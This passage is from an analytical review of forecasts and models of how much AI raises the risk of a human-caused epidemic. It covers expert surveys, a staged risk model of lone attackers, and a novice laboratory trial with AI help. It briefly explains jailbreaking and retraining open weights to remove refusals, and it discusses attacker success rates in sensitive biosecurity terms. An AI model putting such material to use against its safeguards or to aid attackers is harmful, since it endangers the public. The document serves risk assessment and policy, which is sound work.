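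These answers deserve even less confidence than the epidemic forecasts. Righetti reports that the estimates of laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude even without the most extreme ones. Multiplying the group's median on one question by its median on another may also produce an estimate that no respondent would give.

Still, the 1% helps interpret the influenza scenarios. If "non-experts" means roughly these graduates, AI that lets 50% of them succeed raises their success rate about fifty-fold, but the experts' median estimate of the risk of an epidemic rose only about four-fold. If the risk from non-experts is proportional to the share who can make the virus, and every other source of risk stays the same, the rise of 0.95 percentage points implies that non-experts contribute only about 0.02 points of the baseline risk, or some 6% of it. The rest would come from trained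 scientists, states and accidents.

That is one plausible way to reconcile the figures. Another possibility is that respondents expected other obstacles to stop most of the newly capable amateurs. Someone who has made influenza in a well-equipped laboratory would still have to repeat the work in secret, choose a strain that spreads and release it without being caught. Some of those who could do all this may be among the few who would have succeeded without AI.

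### The effect of safeguards

For the safeguard questions, respondents assumed that AI had already enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, then estimated the risk if governments and companies adopted various measures. In the 50% scenario, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with both kinds of measure in place, which removes almost 90% of the increase over the baseline. The institute reports that the combination also brought the risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

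The first kind of measure applies to the AI models. The short version of the finding mentions only protection against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The fuller description adds a much more demanding requirement, that frontier models be proprietary, meaning that the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to itself. Protection against jailbreaking doesn't stop someone who can download a model's weights from retraining it to answer questions it used to refuse. The 0.4% figure therefore applies only if there are strict limits on openly available models as well as better behaviour from the large AI companies.

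Under the second measure, major economies would legally require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious requests. TIME noted in 2025 that companies had no such legal duty. Righetti describes voluntary official guidelines, with considerable variation in practice.

The two measures act on different stages of an attack, since one limits the advice and the other limits the materials. Many of Righetti's interviewees thought of defences as a stack of layers, each with its own gaps. If the two measures worked independently and were equally effective, each would have to remove about two-thirds of the added risk to cut it from 0.95 points to 0.1, which is a strong effect but far from perfect.

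The difference between 0.4% and 0.3% probably understates the risk that AI adds once safeguards are in place, because mandatory screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI and so should lower the ordinary risk too. If screening cut that risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still be doubling the risk in the scenario with safeguards, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Measuring AI's added risk would require the experts' forecast for a world with screening but without the new AI capability.

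Some of the fall to 0.4% could also reflect other changes that respondents expected to accompany the measures, and not the measures themselves. Major economies that pass strict screening laws probably take biological threats seriously, so they may also spend more on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines. The 0.4% figure also applies only if governments and companies adopt the measures. Someone who gave that a 50% chance, and who otherwise agreed with the medians, would put the risk in the influenza scenario at about 0.8%.

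### When respondents expected AI to pass the test

The institute also asked when AI would reach each capability. Most experts expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040, including for the capability measured by the VCT.

After the survey, the institute and SecureBio compared AI models with five teams of virologists on the test to find where the threshold lay. They found that OpenAI's o3 could match the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached the standard in the scenario about long-form questions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, which announced the study, says that both the experts and the superforecasters "significantly underestimate AI progress".

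The respondents have some excuse, because the institute measured the teams' performance only after the survey and nobody could look up the score that AI had to beat. A respondent might have judged AI correctly but misjudged how well a good team of virologists would do.

A better explanation may be that experts overestimate how specialised their knowledge is. Righetti describes an earlier test for which virologists wrote questions they believed would be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. AI systems answered them well, which he takes as a sign that the information was less obscure than the virologists had thought. OpenAI published those results in December 2024, the month the survey started, so the evidence was only just becoming available.

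By 2026, the leading models scored far above expert virologists on the VCT. The condition therefore held throughout the first quarter of 2026 under either wording. The test can no longer separate the most capable models from those that barely meet the standard. Results on other tests of laboratory knowledge are more mixed. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, scored about 44% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%.

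For the influenza scenarios, no trial has shown that AI enables anything close to 10% of non-experts to make the live virus, and a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no significant benefit from language models on simpler tasks. Written tests were much easier for AI to pass than respondents expected, but this doesn't show that respondents were equally wrong about what amateurs can do in a laboratory.

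The timing error's implications for the risk forecasts are debatable. One view is that the baseline was too low. Respondents gave little weight to AI passing the VCT by 2028 and estimated a higher risk if it did, so correcting the error should raise their forecast. On this view, they would now forecast 1.5%.

The opposite view is that the 1.5% was too high. People who expect AI to match virologists only in the 2030s may associate this with a much more powerful system, one that can plan a whole project and direct an amateur from start to finish. Asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, they may have pictured a sudden jump in all of AI's abilities. The o3 model matched the virologists without such a jump. A respondent who learned this could reasonably decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

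Both arguments have some merit. The respondents' conditional forecasts depend partly on what kind of AI they believed could pass the test, and the timing forecasts show that those beliefs were badly wrong.

### Did "today's AI" make an epidemic five times likelier?

TIME headlined its story on the study "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The print version, in TIME's *In the Loop* (2025), also began with the claim that pandemics "could" be five times more likely than a year earlier. The figure comes from the experts' median estimate, which was five times higher if AI passed the test, as it now had.

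The survey provides no basis for the comparison with a year earlier. Both figures are for 2028, and the institute did not ask about the risk in 2024 or 2025. Respondents who learn that AI has passed the test might revise their baseline for 2028, but the revision would reflect what they had learned and would not measure how much the danger grew over twelve months.

TIME also relied on SecureBio's finding that leading systems outperform virologists with doctorates, whereas the scenario required AI to match the top team of five. The institute and SecureBio established separately that AI had done so, so the difference affects TIME's argument but not its conclusion.

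More important is what respondents would conclude from everything else they have learned since. A conditional forecast is a guide to someone's new opinion only if the condition is the only news. Imagine an expert who thought there were two ways in which AI might come to pass the test. Either it had become a real laboratory tutor, in which case the risk was 2.7%, or the test was less demanding than it looked and the risk stayed at 0.3%. With both equally likely, the conditional forecast is 1.5%. If later evidence from laboratories leads this expert to put the chance of the first explanation at only one in four, the forecast falls to 0.9%. The expert has not contradicted the original answer, and AI has still passed the test. (The numbers are invented, but they fit the published median.)

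The headline also leaves out safeguards. The condition concerns what a model can do in a test, but a company may prevent the public version from doing the same. Respondents could make different assumptions about this, and their forecasts should differ between a powerful model without restrictions and one that refuses most dangerous requests. The institute's own safeguard results suggest that the difference could matter a great deal.

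The survey does support a more modest claim. Before they knew how close AI was to this level of skill, both experts and superforecasters judged that AI reaching it would make a large epidemic substantially more likely. Alarm at the test results cannot explain their answers, because they had not seen any. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, made a similar claim when he told TIME that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

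According to TIME, the researchers accepted that readers might distrust the exact numbers, but argued that the overall results were still worrying. The magazine's reasons for doubt were that forecasts of very rare events are especially unreliable and that respondents had misjudged the pace of AI progress. In its newsletter post on the survey, the institute listed better methods for forecasting low-probability events among its plans.

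The institute told TIME that it intended to ask the respondents again, which is the most direct way to check whether their estimates rose five-fold, as they had said they would. A different group of experts and superforecasters has since answered a similar question for Parry and colleagues, months after o3's result became public, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%.

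## A model of attacks by lone actors, and its eleven reviewers

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, splits an attack into stages and puts a number on each, so a reader who disagrees with his result can find which number they dispute. Respondents in the 2025 survey, by contrast, could raise their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% without working out which part of an attack AI would make easier.

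In Righetti's model, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and later turned to sarin gas, would not qualify because too many members took part. Nor would an attack like the anthrax letters of 2001, because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among those least able to start an epidemic today, which leaves the most room for AI to change their chances. Larger groups and states may already have the skills. Because he leaves them out, he regards his result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

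The model multiplies six inputs:

expected deaths a year = number of people × laboratory success × operational success × yearly rate of trying × chance of take-off × deaths per epidemic

The first five give the annual probability of an epidemic. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else.

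### The evidence behind the six inputs

The number of people is one of the better-documented inputs. Righetti starts from US degree statistics, which show that about 2,600 people a year earn a doctorate with relevant laboratory training. He counts today's workforce as 16 years' worth of these graduates, because fewer people took these degrees in the past and older skills go out of date. He then assumes that 60% could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to extend the US figure to the world. This gives about 87,000 people, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with unpublished estimates. The same method gives 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

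Laboratory success is the chance that someone who tries to make a known virus would succeed, given a working laboratory and no police interference. There was almost no direct evidence when Righetti wrote. He found only one earlier set of explicit estimates, in a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues. In that report, 12 experts put the chance at 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices. The 2025 survey implied about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for science graduates.

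As a rough check, he looked at error rates in other skilled work. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps and the worker has a 3% chance of failing each one, a rate he took from a study of surgery, the whole procedure succeeds 65% of the time (0.97^14). That calculation treats the steps as independent, but someone who has got ten steps right is probably good enough to get the eleventh right too. His checks of this kind gave success rates of around 13% for experts and 0.02% for novices, with very wide uncertainty. He settled on 20% for people with doctorates and 1% for science graduates.

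These rates are meant to allow for people who give up. Righetti consulted studies of dieting and gym membership, and his rule of thumb is that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. Under this rule, 32% of those who put in at least a month would last three months, and 8% would last a year.

Operational success is the chance that someone with the laboratory skill would also obtain the materials, work undetected and release the virus. Many of Righetti's interviewees thought this much easier than the laboratory work, although they pointed out that lone attackers are often incompetent. In a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% of 581 attempts succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts, or 21%. Righetti compares these rates with a lower and a higher one from other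 kinds of plot. Two of 32 listed plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded.

He puts the chance of operational success at about 20% for novices in general, then raises it because anyone who can make a virus is probably more capable and determined than most. The size of the increase is unclear, since for science graduates his text gives 50%, his summary table 33%, and the table behind his main results 26%.

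The yearly rate of attempts is the hardest input to estimate. Righetti defines it as the share of people who would put at least a month's work into an epidemic weapon that year. Past cases over thirty years include about two science graduates who might have tried if they had had the means, which he converts to 0.01 per million people a year. If attempts worldwide were as frequent as the known plots against US presidents, the rate would be about 0.1 per million. For science graduates he chooses 0.03, close to the geometric mean of these two figures. He uses a rate ten times higher for people with doctorates, because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work, and 0.01 for everyone else.

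At 0.03 attempts per million graduates a year, today's 20 million science graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in thirty years, compared with the two recorded cases. So the rate is plausible only if most attempts never become public, and Righetti thinks many don't. The US has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, yet some specialists he spoke to believed that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. Attempts may also come in waves, as jihadist attacks in the West did in the 2010s, and a long-run average would then poorly predict the number in any single year.

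The chance of take-off is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds much of his reasoning because it might help an attacker. This is sensible, but it prevents readers from checking a number that affects every result. The 2025 survey was little help, because respondents split into two groups over whether a suitable design exists.

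He estimates deaths from the history of natural epidemics. He takes an average of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 (he has Ebola in mind) to 10 million, somewhat fewer than Covid-19 killed. The average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of his sources imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but only 0.4 to 1.1 million without epidemics that kill over 100 million people.

### The baseline and the AI scenario

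Righetti calls his main AI scenario "AI Lab & Ops Coach" and defines it by the results of two studies. The first is the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza strain. Of its 100 participants, one group gets the best AI models of early 2026, in versions that answer risky questions, and the other gets the internet and 2023-standard AI. In the second study, which tests planning, judges from the national security field give science graduates' attack plans an average of 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams that had only the internet in a 2023 study.

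He also specifies that the AI in the trial cannot replace a top machine-learning engineer, so there is less reason than in the 2025 survey to infer that AI in general has advanced sharply.

The table gives the inputs from the main text of his report. The last two rows show the chance of a successful release in one year, calculated by multiplying the inputs.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
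|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success, both cases | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million a year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try, per million a year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Successful releases a year, baseline | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
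| Successful releases a year, with AI | 1.21% | 3.43% | 1.04% |

For science graduates at baseline, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by a yearly rate of 0.03 per million gives a 0.16% chance of a release each year. The combined figure for all three groups is 0.81%, and with a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.16%. With AI, the combined chance of a release rises to 5.68% a year and the probability of an epidemic to 1.14%.

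People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, even though science graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for 60% of the risk and people with doctorates for 21%.

Righetti labels the operational figures in his tables as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation works only if they are success rates. If 67% of people with doctorates and 26% of the others were stopped, the AI scenario would come to about 2.7% a year, far above his published figure.

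His headline figures come from a simulation. He gives each input a range. Then, 100,000 times, he draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together. The median result is 0.15% a year at baseline, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 1.4%. With AI, the median is 1.05% a year, with 90% of results between 0.15% and 12.75%. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 at baseline to 981,000 with AI.

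The two ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack. Someone who thinks attempts are common will get a high figure both with and without AI, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

As with the survey answers, the mean is higher than the median and is the better guide for decisions. Righetti often assumes lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, for his inputs. If his results have roughly that shape too, the mean is about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% with AI. The same applies to deaths. He reports 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI, but these are the simulation's medians. Multiplying the single-value inputs gives about 4,000 and 28,000.

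### Where the increase comes from

The trial that defines the scenario measures only how much AI helps science graduates, and Righetti changes several other inputs based on judgement. Adding his changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
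| Laboratory success also doubles for people with doctorates | 0.59% |
| Laboratory success also rises tenfold for everyone else | 0.69% |
| People without doctorates also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

If the rate of attempts stays at its baseline, the estimated risk in the AI scenario is about 0.7% a year. The assumption that more people would try is needed for 46% of the increase, while the trial result on its own accounts for about a third.

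The order of the changes affects these shares. If people became twice as likely to try but AI gave them no help in the laboratory, the risk would rise only from 0.16% to 0.20%. Extra attempts add risk mostly because AI has made each one more likely to succeed. Righetti finds the same interaction in his simulations. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if 10% of science graduates could make a virus, and below 33,000 if one graduate in a million tried each year. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000.

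He doubles the rate because he reasons that better odds would attract more attempts, which seems likely enough. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. But he offers no evidence for a factor of two rather than 1.2 or 10, and a laboratory trial could not provide any, because its participants have no wish to hurt anyone.

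The operational half of the scenario, by contrast, doesn't change the calculation, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI helps attackers plan, but it also gets less capable people through the laboratory stage, and they would be worse at everything else. The size of either effect is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. The AI scenario would come to about 2% a year if it used the 50% operational success for novices mentioned in his text instead of the 26% in his table.

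Participants in the trial have three months and a financial incentive to succeed, but Righetti estimates that only 32% of the model's would-be attackers who put in a month would last for three. He still applies the full 10-point gain to all of them. If only those who lasted three months gained the 10 points, science graduates' laboratory success would rise to about 4%, not 11%, and the AI scenario would fall to about 0.7% even with the higher rate of trying. This correction may go too far, because people who persist for longer than three months could gain more than 10 points, and quick early progress might stop others from giving up.

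### A scenario with new viruses

In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps to find a virus that could cause an epidemic. The test is whether a team of experts, working in a secure setting, can produce a design that most members of a panel of national security judges consider likely to cause an outbreak comparable to Covid-19.

Righetti keeps the number of people able to carry out an attack at 981,000, but raises the chance of take-off from 20% to 30% and the average number of deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. In the simulation, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 1.05% to 1.3%, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year (range 4,000 to 985,000). Multiplying the single values gives a higher probability, 1.7%, because the simulation draws the chance of take-off from a range of 10% to 60%, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 24% rather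 than 30%.

For this scenario, the annual probability is a poor measure of how much worse things have become, because it counts an epidemic that kills 10,000 people the same as one that kills 100 million.

### What the eleven reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review the model and supply their own numbers. He picked experts whose published work suggested different views. They included Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorists' use of unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote "Phantom menace or looming danger?", a work on biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters based on their answers in the 2025 survey, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand.

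The task was much more demanding than an ordinary survey. He advised reviewers to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. The reviewers gave a low and a high value for every input and every group of people, saw the estimate the model produced from them, and then gave their own overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. Afterwards they read a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

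The table shows the median overall estimates of the annual probability of an epidemic. The reviewers' ranges run from the median of their 5th percentile estimates to the median of their 95th percentile estimates.

| | Baseline | AI Lab & Ops Coach | With virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
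| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | – |

In the abstract on GovAI's website, Righetti gives the headline figures of 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusion, along with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. In the full report, those two percentages are the reviewers' pooled medians.

The reviewers' baseline risk estimates were about the same as Righetti's, but they expected AI to raise the risk less. The experts' median triples, while his estimate rises seven-fold. This is partly because they expected AI to enable fewer people. Their median for the number able to carry out an attack rises less than five-fold, from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with eleven-fold in his simulation. The pooled medians rise six-fold, but that ratio is imprecise because a baseline rounded to 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.

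The experts' median for expected deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, although their median probability triples. This may be because there are only six experts, so each median is the average of the middle two answers, which may come from different people on each question.

The reviewers' estimates varied widely around the medians. In several cases, one reviewer's entire range for an input lay above another's. The reviewers were also less certain about later steps in the model. Their typical range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for deaths.

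The reviewers' comments show more clearly than the medians where they disagreed with the model. One reviewer considered raising the rate of attempts in the AI scenario but decided that this was "too speculative". Two others made a similar point, so three reviewers objected to the assumption behind almost half of the increase. Another thought that attempts would become more likely in all groups, most of all among science graduates. Five had doubts about treating operational success as a separate input. One of them couldn't see how to estimate it for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, because the two were "too intertwined". Four reviewers said scientists are less prone to extremism than other people, and two said they are more prone.

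One reviewer did not believe AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all. Another thought the cost of equipment and materials would limit the increase, however good the AI's advice became. The model does not account for this objection, because it treats the number of people who can afford an attempt as fixed and sets no cap on how much their success can rise.

The medians may be close partly because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's evidence and reasoning before they gave their numbers, and people tend to stay near a figure they have just seen. Righetti acknowledges this and presents the exercise as a trade-off between giving people more information and anchoring them to it. The review is therefore better evidence that informed people found his inputs reasonable than that they would have reached the same numbers alone. The reviewers' lower estimates for the AI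 scenario are more informative, since any anchoring would have pulled them towards his higher figure.

### Whether terrorism risk can be quantified

Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for machines, whose parts fail at measurable rates and don't adapt to safety measures. Terrorists adapt by switching to a weaker target or an easier weapon, and governments respond in turn. Righetti's model accounts for this only by assuming that better odds of success attract more attempts. It leaves out attackers who switch from explosives to AI-assisted biology because the police have become better at finding bombs, and governments that tighten controls after a first failed attack.

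Another objection is that no one can check the estimate. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, has pointed out that past data do little to validate predictions of events this rare. The chance of a decade without such an attack is 98.5% if the true risk is 0.15% a year and still 90% if it is 1.05%, so such a decade would hardly help anyone choose between the baseline and the AI scenario.

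A shared method also doesn't guarantee similar results. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models to study nuclear terrorism and came to vastly different conclusions. Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can make the result too low if the estimator forgets that anyone who reaches a stage has already passed the earlier ones. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and asked for an overall estimate as well as the inputs, so that they could override the product. One reviewer still felt that the process compounded errors, and wrote, "I lose track of what I think".

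Righetti's main reply is that people will make these decisions whether or not anyone writes down the numbers. An AI company that releases a model after a worrying test, or holds it back, has made a judgement about risk, and an explicit risk model lets others see and dispute the assumptions. He contrasts such explicitness with writing on terrorism that one critic described as "rather vague and imprecise predictions". He also follows advice from earlier debates about such risk models to keep them simple, discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and include experts who disagree. He accepts the description "semi-quantitative" for his model, and an interactive version lets readers enter their own values.

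This is a good defence of using the model to compare assumptions. Its explicit inputs made it possible to see how much of the increase depends on extra attempts, which a survey median could not have shown. The defence is weaker when a decision depends on the absolute level of risk. For example, Righetti concludes that the AI scenario would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which defines it as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His 12,000 extra expected deaths a year meet the threshold for deaths. The damage from those deaths is about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life, a US government figure, but $36 billion at the $3 million he mentions as an alternative. His own range for the damage is $10 billion to $1 trillion.

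He writes that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would be grave, but that governments should weigh them against other dangers to public health, such as natural pandemics. He recommends targeted safeguards on AI systems and compares them to compulsory seatbelts, which made cars safer without banning them.

Some of the uncertainty could shrink. Murray and colleagues (2025) proposed that experts estimate risk from AI systems' benchmark scores, which are quicker to obtain than the results of Righetti's laboratory trial but require more guesswork. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concerns that hands-on skill and uncertain biological data make it hard even to measure AI's effect directly or to set a credible baseline.

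Laboratory success is nevertheless the input that outside researchers have the best chance of estimating more accurately, by watching novices attempt the work with and without AI. Righetti expects much slower progress on estimating how often people try, and suggests that government agencies with access to private information may have more evidence.

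## Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted some of the work of making a virus, about half with help from AI. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many would succeed and estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Most of the forecasters answered again three months later, once they knew the results. The AI group did no better than the other group on the main measure, although the forecasters had expected it to do about twice as well. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

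### The trial and its results

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and most studied science or engineering. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Righetti was a senior author.

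An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with only internet access. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had the same four-hour introduction to language models, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

Participants had five tasks. Three formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. These were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small loop of DNA), and producing a harmless virus in human cells. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and a measurement of RNA. Staff set the goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try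 each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The virus in the trial cannot replicate by itself. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, it is also generally simpler to build than influenza. Participants made it from plasmids that staff supplied, so even those who completed all three core tasks had shown separate skills and had not built a virus from start to finish.

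| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly (molecular cloning) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the team had registered in advance. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and AI users also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. That difference in success rates was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%), but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out after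 random assignment.

Because there were so few successes, the team also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. In this model, AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. The team had not planned this analysis before seeing the results.

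The figure of 1.42 is for a single task. Multiplying that gain across the three core tasks would give an almost three-fold gain, but the model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). One reason may be that AI users did no better than the internet group at DNA assembly, which the full sequence requires. Fourteen AI users produced the virus, compared with nine people in the internet group, but only four of the fourteen also assembled the DNA.

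The evidence that AI helped is clearer for partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one of DNA assembly. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps, rather than 21 of 22. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and get further, which could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

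### What the trial could detect

The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. With a gap that wide, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of a significant result. At the success rate actually found in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled a novice's odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

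The trial is more informative about large gains in percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. That excludes both the 22-point gain in the trial's plan and the 10-point gain that defines Righetti's AI scenario. The comparison with Righetti is loose, because his scenario allows newer AI models and more time. But influenza is the harder virus to make, and it seems unlikely that mid-2025 models would have reached his threshold.

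The trial also measured a success rate of 6.6% for novices without AI. One of the organisers wrote in a post for the AI testing organisation METR (2026) that this rate had been a major point of disagreement. It is well above the 1% chance that Righetti gave science graduates of making a known virus, but the trial's tasks were easier and staff provided the laboratory and materials.

A determined attacker might get more out of AI than these participants did. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment could help a model diagnose the problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so extra use may not have helped much. The trial also left out problems a real attacker would face,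 such as buying equipment and materials without attracting attention. METR's post acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

Nor did the trial include experienced scientists, who account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

### Why AI helped so little

AI was already outscoring virologists on written tests by the time of the trial, and the gap between tests and laboratory work remains wide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the laboratory result with a study of biological tasks done on a computer, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

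A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing the work or watching others do it. Some of the trial evidence fits this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without it became more convinced that the models would have helped.

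But the pattern across tasks does not fit this explanation well. Cell culture, the task on which AI helped most clearly, depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Over half of the internet group managed it too. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly, which depends more on choosing the right fragments and reagents, something one might expect a language model to be good at. AI users sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but did not get the list right any sooner. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, another senior author, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

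In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later examined participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model got both right.

If wrong advice was a major reason participants failed, the trial's result may soon be out of date, because better models would remove that obstacle even if people's manual skills did not improve. We cannot tell from the old transcripts how many participants would have succeeded with correct advice, since they would still have had to recognise it, follow it and carry out the remaining steps.

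### What the forecasters expected

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, and Parry and colleagues then surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The main question was what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gain, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
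| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, and all expected AI to help. The trial's organisers had been less accurate than the median forecaster, even after pilot work and advice from specialists.

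The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists were the least accurate, which is surprising because virologists know the laboratory work. Perhaps they have forgotten how hard it was to learn, or are used to students who can ask a supervisor for help.

The evidence for this ranking is fairly weak, though Parry and colleagues describe the ranking as robust. When they drew repeated random samples from the answers, the order held in a little over 75% of cases. None of their significance tests between groups reached the usual 5% level. The lowest p-value was 0.065, for the virologists' forecasts for the AI group. Because every group guessed too high, people who habitually give low probabilities would have looked accurate here, whatever they knew about laboratories. Superforecasters had shown no such lead on the short-run questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

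The ranking of the forecasters also depends on which result their forecasts are judged against. The virologists badly misjudged how many novices would succeed, but their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which almost exactly matches the trial's post-hoc estimate of a 1.32-fold increase for the core sequence. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' match may well be luck, because the trial's estimate is very uncertain and a ratio of medians need not reflect what any one virologist believed.

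### How the outbreak forecasts changed

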